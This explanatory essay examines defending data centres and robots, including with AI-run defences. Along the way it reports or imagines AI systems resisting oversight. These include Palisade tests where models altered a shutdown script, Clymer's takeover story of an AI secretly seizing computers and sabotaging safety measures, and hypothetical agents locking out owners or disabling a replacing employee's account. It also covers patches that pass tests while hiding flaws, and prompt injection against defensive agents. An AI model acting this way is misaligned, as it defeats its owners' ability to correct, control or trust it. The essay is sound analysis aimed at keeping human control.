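The strikes in the Gulf may have made hardening data centres less provocative. Before 2026, a rival could reasonably ask why anyone would put one underground. The Emirates can now answer that Iranian drones have hit data centres there. But a site that protects bank records from drones looks much like one that protects a bid for superintelligence, so a state with other motives can give the same explanation as an owner with innocent ones.

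How provocative a barrier is depends mostly on whom it could stop. Locks, seals, staff checks and nets against small drones protect a site from thieves and hired arsonists but barely affect what a superpower could do, so no AI company needs to leave them out to reassure China. Deep bunkers and complete secrecy are more provocative because they are mainly useful against states. An owner who builds a bunker anyway could keep q down by letting foreign inspectors see what the computers inside are doing, but the inspectors would also learn where the cooling pipes are, which could help a saboteur.

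## Defence run by AI systems themselves

Malware can start running within seconds, while a guard may need six minutes to reach a fence. Owners therefore leave some of the defence to software that reacts without waiting for a person. The simplest kind monitors a single machine for signs of an attack, and more complex systems look for flaws across a network and repair them. All of these act on their owners' orders, unlike the AI systems in some stories, which defend their own sites for their own purposes.

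### A detector on an army robot

In *Trusted Operations of a Military Ground Robot*, Santoso and Finn (2023) trained a neural network to recognise when somebody is interfering with a robot's commands. They tested it on the GVR-BOT, a 12-kilogram replica of an American army ground vehicle. The robot ran an early version of ROS, a popular set of robot software. That version doesn't encrypt the messages between a robot's parts and does little to check who sent them.

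The researchers replaced the driving commands with irrelevant data from another part of the robot, which then stopped obeying its operator. They recorded ten minutes of driving, with the attack starting about halfway through. They logged 33 readings, such as speed, battery voltage and motor temperature, ten times a second. They turned blocks of these readings into small images so that an image-recognition network could learn to tell normal driving from an attack. The detector reacted only after three suspicious blocks in a row, so that a momentary glitch would not trigger it.

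It recognised all the attack data. With one reading per block, it also wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of the normal data, but with five it made no mistakes. Three five-reading blocks take 1.5 seconds, in which the robot could travel three metres at top speed.

The University of South Australia (2023) announced that the algorithm was "99% successful in preventing a malicious attack", with false alarms below 2 per cent. But the 99 per cent is the share of data that the detector classified correctly, and detecting an attack doesn't prevent it. The detector was also tested on only one type of attack, the same type used in its training. The network may also have learned partly to tell early readings from late ones, because the normal driving came before the attack, and over ten minutes a battery drains and motors warm up. Starting the attack at random times would show whether it had.

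Even a detector this accurate would produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use, because attacks, like spies, are rare. Suppose that it catches 99 per cent of attacks, wrongly flags 2 per cent of normal sessions, and that one session in 10,000 is an attack. In a million sessions there would be 100 attacks, of which the detector would catch 99. It would also raise 19,998 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is

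0.99 × 0.0001 / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200. In the experiment, about half the data came from an attack, and at that rate 98 per cent of the alarms would be real.

An army with 50 robots that each drive one session a day would get about one false alarm a day and one real attack every 200 days. If the robots stopped at every alarm, somebody would probably switch the detector off before a real attack came. This estimate is optimistic, because it allows for only one false alarm per session, and a ten-minute session contains 6,000 readings.

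A second check with the same error rates, such as comparing the commands the operator sent with those the robot received, would help greatly if its mistakes were independent of the first's. About one in five alarms raised by both checks would then be real. But a robot that required a valid signature on every command would have rejected the false data without a neural network.

### A firewall and a sandbox on a drone

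Adelaide University's *New system designed to protect drones from cyber threats* (2026) describes a drone that carries its own firewall and a sandbox for opening suspicious files. It can also use several links at once, such as Wi-Fi and a mobile network, and switch between them if an attacker blocks one.

This would suit a machine like the dairy's inspection drone, which operates all day outside the company's firewall. The sandbox can block a file that does something harmful while under observation, but malware that waits for a date or a signal, like the code in the LiDAR sensor, would look harmless. Each additional link also gives an attacker another way to reach the drone.

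The researchers have demonstrated the software on a drone platform with real onboard hardware and plan further trials to validate it in real time. The university calls the system a "world-first" but says its researchers have only "initiated the development". The university gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so nobody can yet repeat the calculation above for the drone.

### How AI finds and repairs flaws

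Repairing a flaw before an attacker exploits it avoids the need to detect an attack in progress, and developers have been building machines to do this for a decade. DARPA (2016), the American military's research agency, held what it called the first hacking tournament for machines alone, which a system named Mayhem won. In August 2025, seven systems that also used language models competed in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. They had to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that the teams couldn't intervene once they had deployed their systems.

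These systems build a program with extra checks that report when it misuses memory, then feed it huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash, a method called fuzzing. Random changes rarely produce a valid file in a structured format such as a spreadsheet, so a language model reads the code and writes inputs in the right format. A crash proves that the program has a flaw, and an AI agent then reads the crash report and the surrounding code and writes a patch. The system rebuilds the program, tries the same input again and runs the program's ordinary tests. If the program still crashes or fails a test, the agent can try another patch.

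The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them.

No single system did this well. *ATLANTIS* (2025), an account of the winning system, says the system submitted plausible patches for 42 flaws and the organisers accepted 31 of them after inspecting them by hand. Reliability was also poor. A system from the team Lacrosse ran out of memory and stopped working. Its output until then was mostly demonstrations of the same flaw, more than 1,200 of them. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, concludes that a system that reliably applied fairly basic methods could have finished in the top three. Reliability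 matters for a defence that runs unattended, because its owner may not notice for some time that it has stopped.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

*SoK* also describes a separate test of two patching agents on the 63 planted flaws. Experts found that, among patches that passed every automatic check, 20 of 53 (38 per cent) from Claude Code, a programming agent, were wrong, as were 26 of 57 (46 per cent) from a simpler agent.

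Some patches hid the symptom and left the cause in place. For example, an agent might stop an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions. One patch stopped a crash but made a program display the wrong colours along edges, and another introduced a memory leak. This kind of mistake could be dangerous on a robot. A patch might stop a crash by discarding any sensor message that looks odd, including one that describes a person.

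The two agents' patches cost $120 and $222 in model fees, and checking the results took about a week of expert labour for each agent. Both agents used language models from 2025. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but someone would still have to find those that remain. An owner who lets an AI system install its own patches without review avoids the week of checking but has to accept any errors in them.

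### Whether repair outpaces attack

In Project Glasswing, the largest test so far, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that completed AISI's simulated attack, to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity since April. Anthropic also ran the model on open-source software, where it flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical, according to Ticong's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (2026).

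In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that developers had patched almost none of the flaws, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. The secrecy has a reasonable explanation. As Anthropic points out, researchers customarily wait 90 days before publishing a flaw so that owners can update first, and Schneier was writing only two months after the project began. But this custom doesn't explain why there were so few patches. In the link-blog post *Project Glasswing*, skybrian (2026) quotes Anthropic blaming a shortage of people to check the reports, write the patches and get them installed.

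This shortage is easy to believe. If a volunteer needs half an hour to check each report, 23,019 reports take more than 11,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. Many reports may also be wrong or trivial, which the volunteer learns only after reading them.

Owners then have to install the patch. An official at ARPA-H, the American health research agency, told Infosecurity Magazine (*#DEFCON*) that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 in other sectors. An AI system that writes a patch in 45 minutes does little for a hospital that installs it a year later. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw.

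Attackers don't have to wait for a maintenance window. The Cloud Security Alliance, citing another source, says that attackers exploit 28.3 per cent of published flaws within 24 hours. The figure probably covers only the flaws that attackers exploit at all, since most published flaws are never used. Even so, a day is much shorter than 60 days. The Toronto worm used flaws published after its language model was trained, which suggests that AI can make attackers faster still.

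Repair therefore doesn't seem to be keeping up for machines already in use, although AI has made flaws much easier to find. Defenders do better before release, when outsiders don't yet have the program. In October 2025, Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron imagined developers using AI to find and repair flaws before software goes into service (*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier on Security). That would help new models of robot more than those already working in warehouses.

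The essay also describes a hypothetical "self-healing network", in which an organisation's AI patches other companies' software without waiting for them to do it. The three present all this as speculation, and ask who would be liable if such a patch did harm. A more immediate difficulty is that a robot that accepts only software signed by its maker will reject a patch from its owner's AI. The maker could let the owner add a second key, but anyone who stole that key could sign malware for all the owner's robots.

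### AI defenders against AI attackers

*Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested attack and defence in 23 matches between teams of AI agents. Each team got an identical computer with security flaws. One agent defended it while another tried to break into the opponent's. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and all the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic has since replaced with much stronger models.

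Of the 46 teams, 25 repaired at least one flaw and 13 broke into the other side's computer. Only 11 teams repaired a flaw and kept their own computer's services fully running, and only seven of those also kept the opponent out. The researchers conclude that attack and defence are about equally hard when the defender has to keep the service available. The sample is too small to establish that, because it is consistent with the success rate for attack being anywhere from 22 percentage points higher to 14 points lower than the rate for repairing a flaw while keeping services running.

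The rules also helped the defenders, who started with full control of the computer, while the attackers had only its address. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes later matches with other models, in which the attackers again had little success in 20 minutes. A real attacker can come back the next day, which is worthwhile because each attempt costs little.

The defending agents' mistakes are more informative than the score. The agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, including those for SSH, the program that administrators use to log in from another computer, and people sometimes had to redirect them. The agents were carelessly following the researchers' instructions to defend the computers, but an agent that breaks SSH can lock out the administrator along with the attacker.

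### Stories about AI that defends itself

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) is a story about U3, an AI with its own goals that automates research at the company that built it. The company is racing its competitors, so it ignores people who worry about U3's hidden reasoning. U3 pretends to cooperate while it secretly takes control of the company's computers, sabotages the safety measures and spreads copies of itself to rival countries and independent networks. It eventually defeats humanity with a war and engineered diseases.

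An AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to keep control of the computers it runs on. A thief might copy it, a rival AI might take its processors, and its owner might retrain it. The same barrier can keep all three out. The AI's first steps in building that barrier could look like excellent work, since owners want AI systems to close security holes. An owner might not notice that the barrier also worked against them until the AI blocked something they tried to do.

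The story can't show that this is likely, because Clymer chooses what U3 wants and how much its makers overlook. A critic could accept the motive but doubt that training would produce such goals, or that an AI could pursue them for months without making a mistake that revealed them. A model that broke SSH by accident in 2025 would have had trouble hiding a conspiracy, but this is weak evidence that its successors would too.

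There seems to be no documented case of an AI system putting up barriers around its own site unprompted. The closest evidence comes from laboratory tests of shutdown, in which the models had no site to defend or rivals to keep out. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models maths problems and warned them that a script would soon switch their computer off. Some OpenAI models altered the script and carried on. These models resisted an operator, which is part of what Clymer imagines, but they may simply have learned in training to finish their tasks whatever gets in the way.

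A real case might be hard to recognise. If an agent that writes monthly reports disabled the account of the employee who was about to replace it, that would be suspicious, because nobody had asked it to manage accounts. But if the agent also ran the company's security, it could describe the employee as a possible intruder. The owner would then need records that the agent couldn't edit in order to find out what had happened.

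### Barriers that shut out their owners

An AI system can lock out its owners even if it has no secret goals. Suppose the dairy puts an AI agent in charge of its firewalls and accounts. At two in the morning, a robot gets stuck and starts pushing a rack of cheeses towards a wall. The engineer is away from home, so she borrows a laptop and logs in with the emergency account to stop all the robots. The agent blocks her because an unknown computer is trying to shut down the whole warehouse at an odd hour, using an account that nobody has touched for a year.

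A defensive agent that locks out its owner may be behaving sensibly, since a saboteur would look the same. Owners tend to act strangely in emergencies, which is also when they most need to get in. Training the agent on ordinary days won't help much, because it will learn that an engineer normally logs in from her desk at nine, and an emergency login won't fit that pattern.

An attacker could also provoke a lockout deliberately. A defending agent has to read emails, file names and records of failed logins, and a prompt injection in any of them might make it treat the owners as intruders. Giving the agent more control over the barrier increases what an attacker can gain by fooling it.

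A barrier that only an AI could open would lock out its owner and anyone the owner wanted to admit. If states ever agreed to the inspections that supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction propose, such a barrier would make the agreement hard to carry out.

### Keeping a way in for people

The case for human access is that AI defenders make mistakes that somebody has to correct. They write faulty patches that pass every test, and they disable services they should have left alone. If the AI turned out to have goals of its own, the owner would need access even more, and the AI would have more reason to remove that access.

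But an attacker may be able to use any access that an owner has, as LiteLLM's developers found when somebody stole two engineers' tokens. People can also abuse access that others gave them willingly. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) describes "Jia Tan", a contributor to XZ Utils, a compression tool in many versions of Linux, who tried to plant a back door in it. Jia Tan had spent about two years earning the trust of the volunteer who maintained the tool.

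A person also discovered the back door in XZ Utils, in March 2024, after noticing that SSH logins were taking half a second longer than usual. An AI maintainer might have been no harder to deceive, as the attack on Cline's agent suggests. The case therefore doesn't show that XZ Utils should have had no human contributors.

Owners can make their access much safer without making it harder to use. Suppose the dairy's engineer holds the only emergency key. In a given year there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody steals it, and in any emergency a 10 per cent chance that nobody can reach her. The dairy could instead give keys to three people and require any two of them. A thief would then have to steal at least two keys, and the chance of that is

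3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12 per cent. The dairy would be locked out only if at least two of the three were out of reach, which has a chance of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8 per cent. Both risks fall. The calculation assumes that the three people are independent, so they shouldn't keep their keys in the same drawer or go on holiday together.

The emergency route also has to be outside the AI's control. If the agent can edit the list of people who may log in, a rule telling it never to remove the owners is only an instruction, like the one that failed to protect Summer Yue's email. The dairy could keep the owners' access on a separate device whose settings the agent can't change. It could also make the agent's blocks expire after an hour unless a person renews them. A mistaken lockout would then end by itself, but an attacker willing to wait could try again every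 hour.

That is still too slow for the engineer with the falling cheeses, so the robots also need a stop button that doesn't require a login. A switch that cuts power to the agent's computer gives the owner a last resort, if somebody can reach it and the site can run safely without the agent. An intruder could use the switch too, which is a reason to keep it behind a locked door. The switch works only while the agent runs in one place. In Clymer's story, U3 has copies in other countries, so cutting the power at one data centre wouldn't stop it.
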